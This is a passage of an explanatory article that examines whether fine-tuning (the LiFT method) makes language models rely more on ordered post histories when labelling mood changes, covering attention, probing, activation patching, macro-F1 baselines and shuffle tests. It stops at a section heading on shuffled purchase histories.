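# Probing and activation analysis as evidence that fine-tuning makes a language model rely more on ordered history

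## Background: how a language model reads a history, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. With a suitable prompt, it can also label text. For instance, a researcher can give it a series of dated posts by one person and have it label the latest one as a change of mood. The post to be labeled is the current post, and the earlier posts, in time order, are the history. Some researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on such timelines and then ask whether it uses the history and its order more than it did before. They also ask whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can show this.

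Suppose a user writes on Monday about crying at work, on Wednesday about laughing all through lunch with a sister, and on Friday, "Quiet day at home." Friday's post alone gives little sign of a change in mood. After Wednesday's lunch, it may mark a dip. If the two earlier posts were swapped, Friday's post would follow the one about crying and might mark a recovery. A model that uses only Friday's words gives the same label in both cases, and also when the earlier posts are missing.

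The difference matters to anyone who would act on the label. In *LiFT*, Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on such timelines, partly with mental-health monitoring in mind, and conclude from the activations that this training makes a model rely more on ordered history. They intend their models for research only and warn against clinical use without professional oversight. If a support service did use one, and its labels were based only on the latest message, a calm post could hide a long decline and a single dark joke could raise an alarm. The service would also be collecting months of private writing for no benefit.

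A good score on a test set cannot show that a model relies on ordered history, because the current post may be enough to predict the label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks: results on a finite test set do not guarantee which mechanism produced the behaviour. Researchers therefore look inside the model for evidence of the mechanism.

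### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It also needs information about where each token stands. One classic method, which *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) sets out, adds a position vector to the word vector:

$$e_t = E(x_t) + p_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $E$ maps it to a vector, and $p_t$ depends only on the position. Other models, including the Llama family, encode the distance between tokens in a later step of the computation. Either way, the order of the text is available to the model from the start, though its answers may not depend on that order.

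The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector of every token:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Barez and colleagues use this form, which leaves out some rescaling steps. $\text{Attn}$ is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. $\text{MLP}$ is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The model's vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any information about Monday in Friday's hidden states must have come through attention.

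Ali and colleagues run their internal analyses on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Models of that size in OLMo's second and third generations have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). In such a model, a post of 22 tokens, about the average in the mood data that Ali and colleagues use, yields 704 hidden states, or about 2.9 million numbers. That is too many to inspect by eye, so researchers need methods that reduce them to a few scores.

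### Attention runs in one direction

Within each layer, several attention heads work in parallel (32 of them in the OLMo models just mentioned). For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of token $t$ with the key of each token $j$ that it may draw on, and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})} \qquad \text{for } j \le t$$

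where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for one token add up to 1. The head then takes the average of the value vectors under these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the hidden state of token $t$.

Most current chat models are decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. A mask enforces the condition $j \le t$ by setting the attention weight of every later token to zero. In an encoder, the other main design, a word can also draw on the words to its right, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Because the mask prevents later text from altering earlier hidden states, the keys and values of past tokens never change. Software can therefore store and reuse them as the model generates more text, a technique that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

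Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write the constraint as

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

so that a hidden state is a function of the tokens up to and including its own, and of nothing else in the prompt. Apply this to a timeline in which the history comes before the current post. Swap Friday's "Quiet day at home" for any other sentence, and every hidden state on Monday's and Wednesday's tokens stays exactly as it was. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the history's hidden states and the current post is zero, given the text up to the end of the history.

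A run of gloomy posts makes another gloomy post more likely, so the history's hidden states can support a guess about the current post or its label. But they cannot contain the current post itself or any comparison between it and the history. The model can make that comparison only at the tokens of the current post or after them, which can attend to the history's hidden states but cannot change them.

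Ok and Lee show that the constraint has large effects in practice. They gave 21 decoder-only models reading-comprehension questions with four answer options, and put the passage either before the question and options or after them. Accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was about the same as with no passage. When the passage came last, the final token could still attend to the whole prompt, but the model had computed the hidden states of the options without the passage.

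Two further experiments link the gap to the mask. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Flan-T5, a family of models whose encoder attends in both directions, showed a gap of only 2.3 points. (Ok and Lee also report almost no gap for encoder-only models such as BERT, but those models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.) In a timeline, placing the history first, as Ali and colleagues do, lets the current post's tokens attend to the history, but it does not guarantee that the model uses it.

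### Instruction tuning, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, after which it tends to carry out a request instead of just continuing the text. Such a model can often do a new task from the prompt alone, which sometimes includes a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Prompting does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

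Further fine-tuning trains the instruction-tuned model on examples of a particular task, here timelines with known labels. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label more probable. The starting model is the instruction-tuned model before this further training. Any claim that fine-tuning increased the use of history is about the difference between the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

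Updating billions of weights is expensive, and many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The scaling factor $s$ is fixed. With $r = 16$, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many. Ali and colleagues insert these adapters into both the attention and MLP layers. The model keeps the same layers and hidden-state size, so a researcher can take the same measurement at, say, layer 12 before and after fine-tuning.

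### Three measurements

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property, while the language model stays unchanged. The researcher runs many labelled timelines through the model, collects a hidden state from each (or the average over a region such as the history), and fits a weight matrix and an offset that turn this vector into a score for each label. The probe's accuracy, or a similar score, on examples left out of the fitting is the property's decodability at that layer. Repeating this at every layer of both models gives two curves to compare.

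To measure attention, the researcher takes the weights $a_{t,j}$ at the position from which the model predicts its label and adds up those that fall on each region of the prompt, such as the instruction, the history and the current post. The totals are shares that sum to 1, for example 0.2 on the history. Dividing the weight on each past post by the history's total shows how the history's share is spread over recent and older posts.

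Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of the model with those from another run, and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with some of its activations overwritten by the saved ones, and observes how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For a timeline, the clean run is the model's pass over the true input, and the corrupted run is its pass over an altered one, such as the same posts in shuffled order. If $M$ is a measure of performance, the number that comes out is

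$$M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with corrupted hidden states})$$

and a large positive value means that the replacement did harm. Both this measurement and the probe's score depend on the choice of performance measure, and in work on mood changes that choice has a large effect.

### Macro-F1

Changes of mood are rare compared with posts in which nothing changes, and plain accuracy rewards a model for ignoring them. The usual remedy is macro-F1. For each class, let TP be the number of posts that the model correctly puts in the class, FP the number that it wrongly puts there, and FN the number that belong there but receive another label. Then

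$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose 100 posts have the three mood labels that Ali and colleagues use: 80 show no change, 10 show a switch (the emotional state changes) and 10 show an escalation (the existing state grows more intense). A model labels them as follows.

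| True label | Labelled "no change" | Labelled "switch" | Labelled "escalation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (80) | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Switch (10) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation (10) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For "no change", TP is 70 and both FP and FN are 10, so F1 is 140/160, or 0.875. For each of the other two classes, all three counts are 5, so F1 is 0.5. The macro-F1 is (0.875 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.625, and the accuracy is 80%.

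A constant predictor gives the same label to every input. If it always answers "no change", its accuracy is also 80%. Its F1 on that class is 160/180, or about 0.89, but it scores 0 on the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.30. If it always answers "switch", its F1 is 20/110 on that class and 0 on the others, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.06. On data like these, a rule can therefore get a macro-F1 near 0.06 without using the history or the current post.

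## The LiFT study: its training, its scores and its claim

LiFT (Longitudinal Instruction Fine-Tuning) is a way of training an instruction-tuned model to label items in a dated sequence. Ali and colleagues applied it to five open-weight models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave each trained model and its starting model the same prompts. Their paper has two versions, which differ in training settings and many scores. The figures below come from the second version unless otherwise noted. Ali and colleagues promise in a footnote to release the code upon acceptance, but as of early December 2026 no public repository seems to exist.

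### The data

The study trains and tests on three datasets, with an 80/20 split. AnnoMI contains transcripts of motivational interviews, a style of counselling, with each client remark labelled as leaning towards changing a habit, against it, or neither way. LRS contains Twitter threads about rumours, and TalkLife contains the mood timelines. The study uses two more datasets only for testing: mood timelines from Reddit, and threads from the forum Change My View (CMV), labelled by whether a reply changed the original poster's mind.

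To build LRS, Tseriotou, Chan and colleagues (2023, *Sig-Networks Toolkit*) put the tweets of each thread in time order, compared the number supporting the rumour with the number denying or questioning it, and marked the points where the balance switched. An LRS label therefore depends on earlier tweets. LiFT's printed prompt does not quite match these labels, because it describes a task in which a single author explicitly reverses an earlier stance.

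All the internal analyses use data from TalkLife, a peer-support network. In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*, Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) took 500 timelines from 500 users, each covering about two weeks around a change in how often the user posted. Three annotators marked switches and escalations, and a mark counted if at least two of them agreed. Either kind of change can span several posts, all of which get the label. Of the 18,702 posts, 2,018 were labelled as escalations, 885 as switches and 15,799 as no change.

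These labels are noisy. Of the posts that any annotator marked as a switch, at least two annotators agreed on only 30%, and all three on 8%. For escalations, the figures were 50% and 19%. The annotators could see the whole timeline, including later posts, other users' comments and the emotion the poster had chosen for each post. A model that reads only the history and the current post lacks some of this information, so it could not reproduce every label even if it used the history perfectly.

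### What the model reads

A LiFT prompt consists of the task instruction, up to three demonstrations (other timelines with their labels), the query, and a marker after which the model writes its answer. In the query, one pair of markers encloses the history, then another encloses the current post. Indices on the earlier posts count back from the current one, so in the three-post example, Wednesday's is t-1 and Monday's is t-2. If the prompt is too long, the software drops the oldest posts first and always keeps the current one.

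It is unclear whether the history at test time included labels. Ali and colleagues' formula for the history contains only posts and timestamps, but their template for TalkLife shows each earlier post in the timeline followed by its label, with a question mark after the last post. If the test prompts had that form and used the true labels, a model could often succeed by repeating the previous label, since changes can last for several posts. It would then rely on the history, but mostly on the annotators' labels and very little on what the user wrote.

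### How LiFT trains the model

Training goes through the three datasets in order of difficulty, which is called a curriculum.

| Stage | Dataset | Demonstrations per prompt | Mean tokens per timeline | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AnnoMI | 1 | 142 | 4 |
| 2 | LRS | 2 | 216 | 8 |
| 3 | TalkLife | 3 | about 1,000 | 16 |

Each stage starts from the previous stage's adapters. The last stage trains on TalkLife, the same dataset that the internal analyses use.

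LiFT also changes the input. To the vector of each token it adds a second vector that encodes four facts about the token:

$$x'_t = x_t + W\,\text{MLP}\big([E_1(p_t);\ E_2(r_t);\ E_3(\tau_t);\ E_4(z_t)]\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's position in the prompt, $r_t$ is how many posts before the current one the token's post comes, and $\tau_t$ is that post's place in the timeline, counted from the start. $z_t$ identifies the label, but only on the label tokens of the demonstrations. It takes an empty value throughout the query, so the true answer cannot leak in through $z_t$. Each $E$ is a learned table of vectors, and the semicolons mean that the four vectors are joined end to end. A small network followed by the matrix $W$ then brings the result to the size of a token vector.

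For a word in Monday's post, $r_t$ is 2 and $\tau_t$ is 1. The starting model has to infer this information from the text, whereas LiFT supplies it at every token. The two models therefore differ in their inputs as well as their weights. The added signals also complicate any test with shuffled posts, because they could move with the posts or stay in their old places.

The training objective is a weighted sum of four losses:

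$$L = w_1 L_{\text{prompt}} + w_2 L_{\text{answer}} + w_3 L_{\text{class}} + w_4 L_{\text{history}}$$

The first training objective is ordinary next-token prediction on the prompt, leaving out the history. The second trains the model to write the correct label. The third trains a separate classifier that uses the final-layer hidden state at the marker that opens the answer to choose among the labels from all three training datasets.

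The last three terms use focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. In its basic form, if $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a common choice, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.49 when $p$ is 0.3. This helps with rare classes because a model soon predicts "no change" with high confidence, and those posts then contribute little to the loss.

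The fourth loss is the most important one for the claim about history. It averages the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of the query's history,

$$h_H = \frac{1}{|I_H|}\sum_{t \in I_H} h_t$$

and trains a classifier to predict the label from this average alone. Because of the attention mask, $h_H$ contains nothing of the current post. The classifier has to guess on the basis of Monday and Wednesday how Friday will be labelled, and the training adjusts the model's adapters to make that guess easier. None of the other three losses is computed at the history's tokens, though they can still influence those tokens' hidden states through attention. So LiFT directly trains the decodability of the label from the history, which is also what one of the paper's internal analyses measures.

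### Scores

Ali and colleagues tested five models on five datasets with 0, 1 and 3 demonstrations, for a total of 75 comparisons. LiFT's macro-F1 was higher than the starting model's in 72 comparisons, equal in one and lower in two. The two decreases were .001 for OLMo-1B on TalkLife and .030 for Qwen-14B on CMV, both without demonstrations. The average score across models and datasets rose from .295 to .383 without demonstrations, from .314 to .430 with one, and from .327 to .458 with three. Average gains were smaller on the two datasets not used in LiFT's training, at .047 to .109.

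The paper also gives significance tests for four of the models (all but the largest), and 49 of those 60 differences were significant after correction for multiple testing. These tests resample the test posts, but each model was trained only once, so they cannot measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The three random seeds in the tables affect only the test runs, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so the reported variation is close to zero.

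Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer. On LRS, OLMo-7B scored between .124 and .128 before fine-tuning. The paper's statistics show that about half the LRS posts are in each class, and giving the same label every time would score about .33 on a balanced set. The much lower score suggests that many of the model's answers matched neither label. Training that only taught the model to reply with a valid label would then raise the score considerably, regardless of how the model used the history.

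The CMV results bear more directly on history. The earlier material in CMV could come from the same discussion thread or from the author's previous discussions. For OLMo-7B, LiFT's advantage was .051 to .067 with the author's earlier discussions on all topics, but only .006 to .008 with the same thread. LiFT's advantage was smallest with the preceding turns of a thread, which are the material in CMV most like the history in a mood timeline.

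### Ablations

An ablation retrains the model with one component removed at a time. The next table gives macro-F1 averaged over all five datasets and all three demonstration counts, calculated from the paper's detailed results. "Ordinary fine-tuning" uses the same data and LoRA but none of LiFT's special components.

| | OLMo-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | .246 | .325 | .433 |
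| Ordinary fine-tuning | .295 | .326 | .452 |
| LiFT without the added embeddings | .292 | .306 | .453 |
| LiFT without the curriculum | .293 | .342 | .451 |
| LiFT without the history loss | .296 | .357 | .454 |
| Full LiFT | .430 | .387 | .483 |

In Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, removing the history loss lowers the score by about .03, roughly half of LiFT's total gain over the starting model. That fits the idea that training on the history helps, but the difference is small and comes from single training runs, and Ali and colleagues describe the effect of this loss as mixed. The loss could also help without making the model use history more at test time, for example by giving it further training signal about what the labels mean.

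The OLMo-7B column shows much larger drops, but its scores may not be comparable with each other. Removing any one component eliminates most of the gain and leaves the model where ordinary fine-tuning would have left it. On TalkLife, however, the scores of all the reduced OLMo-7B models are identical to three decimals in the two versions of the paper, while the score of full LiFT rose from .104, .121 and .123 (for 0, 1 and 3 demonstrations) to .298, .305 and .324. The stated training also changed, from two passes over the data per stage to one. The reduced models' scores may therefore have been carried over from the earlier setup. The Llama-8B scores did change between versions, and Qwen-32B is new in the second, so those columns are a better guide.

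### The claim about history

Ali and colleagues conclude from their analyses of the model's internal workings that LiFT "increases reliance on temporally structured historical context". In the first version, they reject the alternative that training merely makes the model better at classifying the current post.

Four analyses support the claim: linear probes on several regions of the prompt, a measurement of which past posts receive attention, a measurement of how attention is divided among the regions, and activation patching with hidden states from a shuffled history. All four use OLMo-7B on TalkLife, so the claim about LiFT in general rests on one model and one dataset. The patching uses 150 test posts. OLMo-7B also had the largest average gain of the five models, so it may not be typical. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the analyses do not fully explain the mechanisms behind the gains,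 and that they tested the models only in controlled experiments.

### TalkLife scores beside constant answers

On TalkLife, the starting OLMo-7B scores .029, .008 and .064 with 0, 1 and 3 demonstrations, while LiFT scores .298, .305 and .324. These scores alone don't show how much of this large improvement a model could achieve without reading the posts.

Suppose that a predictor gives the same label to all $N$ posts, and that the label is correct for $n$ of them. Then TP is $n$, FP is $N - n$ and FN is 0, so the F1 score for that class is

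$$F1 = \frac{2n}{2n + (N-n)} = \frac{2n}{N+n}$$

and the other classes score 0. With the counts for the full dataset, where $N$ is 18,702, this gives:

| Label given to every post | $n$ | F1 for that class | Macro-F1 over three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15,799 | 31,598 / 34,501 = .916 | .305 |
| Escalation | 2,018 | 4,036 / 20,720 = .195 | .065 |
| Switch | 885 | 1,770 / 19,587 = .090 | .030 |

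Two of the starting model's scores, .029 and .064, are almost exactly those for always answering "switch" and always answering "escalation". LiFT's three scores are all close to .305, the score for always answering "no change", and below the .333 that Tsakalidis and colleagues report for a predictor that picks labels at random in proportion to their frequency. Each model may therefore give the same label to nearly every post, and LiFT may mainly have replaced a rare label with the common one. That change would raise macro-F1 about tenfold if the model had always answered "switch" before, or nearly fivefold if it had always answered "escalation", even if the model used neither the history nor the current post.

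This is an inference from the scores, since the paper does not publish how often each model gave each label. Other results give it some support. On AnnoMI without demonstrations, OLMo-7B and Llama-8B both score exactly .207 before LiFT, and Llama-8B still scores .207 afterwards, as would happen if every item got the same answer in all three cases. Ali and colleagues also report that LiFT corrects about ten of OLMo-7B's errors for every new one it introduces, compared with 1.2 to 2.1 for the three other models they tested in this way. On TalkLife, switching from always answering "escalation" to always answering "no change" would correct the answers for 15,799 posts and make 2,018 wrong, a ratio of about 8. But OLMo-7B's reported ratio is a median over all five datasets, so it is only weak evidence about TalkLife.

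No constant answer would produce the .008, which would make more sense if the model often failed to give a valid label. The mix of classes in the test set is also uncertain. In the original data, 2,903 of 18,702 posts (15.5%) belong to a change, but LiFT's table of dataset statistics gives an event frequency of .34 for the same collection. If 34% of the test posts were changes, always answering "no change" would give an F1 of 1.32 / 1.66, or .795, for that class and a macro-F1 of .265. LiFT would then score .03 to .06 above the constant predictor, a larger but still small margin.

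A larger uncertainty is which classes the average covers. In the first version of the paper, the TalkLife average left out "no change". This can be seen from the starting OLMo-7B's score without demonstrations, .056, which is the mean of .112 for escalation and .000 for switch. The second version does not say whether the average still leaves out "no change". If it does, always answering "no change" would score 0, and the best constant answer, "escalation", would score only .097. LiFT's scores of about .3 would then show a real ability to find mood changes, and the starting model's low scores would suggest that it hardly ever found one.

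The other models' scores make the three-class average more likely. Without any training on TalkLife, OLMo-1B reaches .290 with three demonstrations and Qwen-32B reaches .304, both near the constant predictor's .305. If the average covered only the two kinds of change, OLMo-1B would nearly match a classifier that Tsakalidis and colleagues trained on thousands of these posts, which averaged .314 on those two classes. A switch from two classes to three would also put OLMo-7B's unchanged ablation scores on TalkLife on a different scale from full LiFT's new score. In either case, the starting model scores near the bottom of the scale, so a corrupted history has little room to lower its score (a floor effect).

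Older and much smaller models did considerably better on this dataset. Tsakalidis and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an encoder, to label each post by itself, which gave a macro-F1 of .534 over the three classes. Feeding its representations of the posts into a second network that reads the timeline as a sequence gave .580. That network reads in both directions, so it could also draw on later posts, which LiFT never sees. Tseriotou and colleagues later used only the current post and its history, and their best models scored .563. Both studies used five-fold cross-validation rather than LiFT's single split, so small differences from LiFT's scores would mean little. The gap here is more than .2.

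On TalkLife, a model can score .534 without seeing any history, and reading the rest of the timeline raised the score by only .046. Most of what these models could learn about the labels was in the current post. Even if LiFT had raised OLMo-7B's score to .5, that would not have shown that the model used the user's posts from earlier in the week.

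## What it means to rely on history, and on its order

A model relies on something in its input if changing that thing would change the output. A researcher can easily test whether a language model relies on history by running it on the same current post twice, once with the original history and once with an altered one, and comparing the outputs.

To get a number, take a score $S$, such as macro-F1 on a test set. Let $S(H)$ be the score when every current post comes with its true history, and $S(H')$ the score when the history is missing or is not the true one. Let $S(\pi_k H)$ be the score when the same earlier posts appear in random order, where $\pi_k$ is one of $K$ different shuffles. Then

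$$R_{\text{history}} = S(H) - S(H')$$

$$R_{\text{order}} = S(H) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(\pi_k H)$$

are the model's history reliance and order reliance. The instruction, the demonstrations and the current post stay the same throughout. Averaging over several shuffles guards against one that happens to be unusually mild or harsh.

If a model has a macro-F1 of .50 with true histories, .40 with none and .48 with shuffled ones, its history reliance is .10 and its order reliance is .02. Shuffling the posts removes only a fifth of the gain from history.

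None of the four analyses behind the LiFT claim computes either difference. Ali and colleagues shuffle histories, but they then transplant the resulting activations into a run on the intact prompt, which is a different test from scoring the model on the shuffled prompt. Scoring the model does not require access to its activations.

The choice of $S$ matters here too. Macro-F1 moves only when a label changes, so a model that answers "no change" to nearly every post, as OLMo-7B may do on TalkLife, would show almost no reliance even if the history pushed its probabilities up and down. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label is more sensitive. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, built such a measure to find out whether translation models use the preceding sentences. If $c_i$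 is the current text, $H_i$ what came before it and $y_i$ the correct output, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q(y_i \mid c_i, H_i)}{q(y_i \mid c_i)}$$

where $q$ is the probability under the model. It is positive when context makes the correct output more probable. Fernandes and colleagues used one model for both probabilities, so that the result could not reflect a difference between two models. Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context. Further sentences added little, and on the source-language side they sometimes reduced it.

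### Reliance without benefit

Both formulas mix how much the output depends on the history with whether that dependence helps. Suppose removing the history changes the labels of 20 posts out of 100, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, so history reliance comes out as zero, even though a fifth of the labels depended on the history. It therefore helps to report the share of changed labels alongside the change in score.

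A model can rely heavily on history without making better predictions. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) uses 6,580 snapshots of the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. A model estimated each patient's risk with and without its own previous assessment in the prompt. Including that assessment changed the later estimates by 14.9 percentage points on average. Yet the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, went from .545 to .541, where guessing would score .5. The error grew in 46% of the later snapshots and shrank in 30%.

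So even a sound demonstration that fine-tuning increases history reliance would leave open whether the extra reliance improves the labels.

### Removing the history or replacing it

Removing the history is the simplest change, but it makes the prompt shorter and less like the prompts the model was trained on. In LiFT's training data, only the first post of each timeline has an empty history, which is about one TalkLife example in 37. A fine-tuned model might do badly on such prompts just because they are unfamiliar. Fernandes and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the amount of context during training.

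Another option is to replace the history with other text. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) compares translations made with the five preceding sentences to translations made with random tokens of about the same length. Random tokens preserve the length but are stranger input than an empty prompt. For mood timelines, another user's history would be a better substitute because it is natural text from the same forum and only the person is different.

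O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, took a more thorough approach and trained a new model for each kind of altered context. Their measure is the share of the context's useful information that an alteration destroys:

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Each $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, for a model trained and tested with that kind of context. An $A$ of 0 means the altered context helps prediction as much as the original, and an $A$ of 1 means it helps no more than having no context. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on Wikipedia text, and the alteration was applied to a stretch of 512 tokens.

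| Change to the earlier text | Information lost for the next 256 tokens | Information lost for the 256 tokens after those |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Replace with older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

The specific content of the earlier text mattered, since older text on much the same topic was a poor substitute. Word order mattered too, but sentence order mattered little.

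These figures describe what a model of this type could learn to extract from altered text, not what an existing model uses. O'Connor and Andreas also tested a model trained on ordinary text by altering the text only at test time, and some results changed a lot. A retrained model lost only 20% of the information in the nearer range when every word except the nouns was deleted, but the model that had not been trained on such deletions did considerably worse with them. A drop at test time can therefore come from lost information or from the oddness of the input. Testing a claim about a particular fine-tuned model requires altering the text at test time, since retraining would produce a different model, but the comparison is fair only if the altered prompts are not much stranger than the unaltered ones.

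### Four things a model could be using

Ali and colleagues conclude that LiFT relies more on "temporally structured history". The phrase could mean at least four things, and one can imagine a simple model that uses each.

- **Content.** The model takes the average mood of all the earlier posts and calls Friday's post a switch if it departs from that average.
- **The latest post.** The model compares Friday's post with Wednesday's and ignores everything before.
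- **Order.** The model checks whether the user's happiest earlier post came before or after the gloomiest one, and reads Friday's post as part of a decline or a recovery. (It has to read the posts to do this, so it depends on their content too, but its answer can change when only their order does.)
- **Gaps.** The model ignores what the earlier posts say and counts the days since the last one, treating a long silence as a sign of a switch.

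The table shows what happens to each model's answers, given a history of perhaps ten posts. Both shuffles move the texts but leave the dates in place.

| The model uses | Remove the history | Keep only the latest earlier post | Shuffle all earlier posts | Shuffle all but the latest | Alter the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | can change | can change | same | same | same |
| The latest post | can change | same | can change | same | same |
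| Order | can change | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Gaps | can change | same | same | same | can change |

Removing the history affects all four models, so this test doesn't distinguish them. A full shuffle, the usual test of order, also affects the model that uses only the previous post, because a different post now comes just before Friday's. The cleaner test of order keeps the post before Friday's in place and shuffles the rest of the history. Finding a model that uses the time between posts requires changing the dates, for example by stretching a one-day interval to ten days without changing the text.

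Real models probably mix these habits, and the mix matters in practice. Changes of mood often span several posts, so the previous post alone may be a good guide. If a support service found that older posts did not improve its model's accuracy, it could delete them.

### What else a shuffle changes

A shuffle meant to change only the order of the posts can also change which post comes last. With $m$ earlier posts, a random shuffle leaves the most recent one in last place with probability $1/m$, so with ten posts, a different post comes last 90% of the time.

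Models treat text differently depending on its position, even when the text is meaningless. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token several times in a prompt, with random tokens in between, and ended the prompt with the same token. They then measured how much probability the model gave to each of the tokens that had followed the earlier repetitions. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts so that no position had more meaningful content than another. Mistral still gave more probability to tokens that followed late repetitions, while Falcon-Mamba gave more to those that followed early ones. A model that gives more weight to late text could react strongly to a shuffled timeline without tracking how the user's mood developed.

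A shuffle can even improve some scores. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) tested 50 random shuffles of the events in patients' records on a neural network (not a language model) that gives older events less weight. Most measures got worse, but recall, the share of true cases that the network found, went up. The study suggests that important early diagnoses count for too little in the true order, and a shuffle can move them to where they count for more.

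A shuffle also separates posts that belong together. Two neighbouring posts stay next to each other in the same order with probability $1/m$, so on average fewer than one of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ten-post history survives. If a user writes "She finally called back" the day after writing about a quarrel with a sister, the shuffled version may not make clear who called. Errors would then show that the model needs coherent text, which is a weaker finding than that it tracks mood over time. A less disruptive method is to cut the text in two and swap the halves. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) does this with clinical notes on children with suspected appendicitis, to avoid the incoherence of a full shuffle. The predictions of several language models still changed noticeably.

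LiFT labels the earlier posts with indices such as t-1 and t-2, so what a shuffling test shows also depends on whether the indices move with the posts. If they do, the prompt lists the posts out of sequence, but a model could still work out the true order from the indices. A drop in its score would show that it depends on where the posts appear in the prompt. If the indices stay in place, Monday's post might get Wednesday's index, and the prompt no longer shows the true order. A drop would then show that the model depends on the sequence of events as the prompt presents it. Ali and colleagues say only that they shuffled the posts while preserving the history span, which fits either version.

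Some histories are too short to shuffle. The first post in a timeline has no earlier posts, and the second has only one. TalkLife has about 1,000 such posts, or 5% of the total. Including them in the average makes order reliance look smaller than it is.

### Older tests of shuffled history

Researchers shuffled conversation histories well before instruction-tuned models existed. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained small dialogue models on intact conversations, then altered the history in ten ways at test time and measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The figures below come from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary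 forward.

| | Perplexity, true history | Shuffled | Reversed | Last utterance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.9 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Transformer | 28.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +3.3 |

The transformer, the design that today's language models use, performed worse when earlier utterances were missing than when they were in the wrong order, while the reverse was true of the LSTM. The two models differed much more on scripted restaurant bookings, where shuffling raised the LSTM's perplexity from 1.3 to about 45 and the transformer's from 1.07 to 1.45. Because there was no separate current post, these shuffles could also move the utterance that the model had to answer, yet the transformer's perplexity still hardly rose.

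Other early studies also found little sign that models relied on order. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) found that models trained on shuffled conversations came within 2% of models trained on ordered ones. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that shuffling or replacing distant words made no notable difference to overall perplexity. All these models were far weaker than current ones (the transformer that Sankar and colleagues tested had two layers), so the results are a reason to test for order reliance but not a basis for predicting the outcome.

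### Shuffled purchase histories

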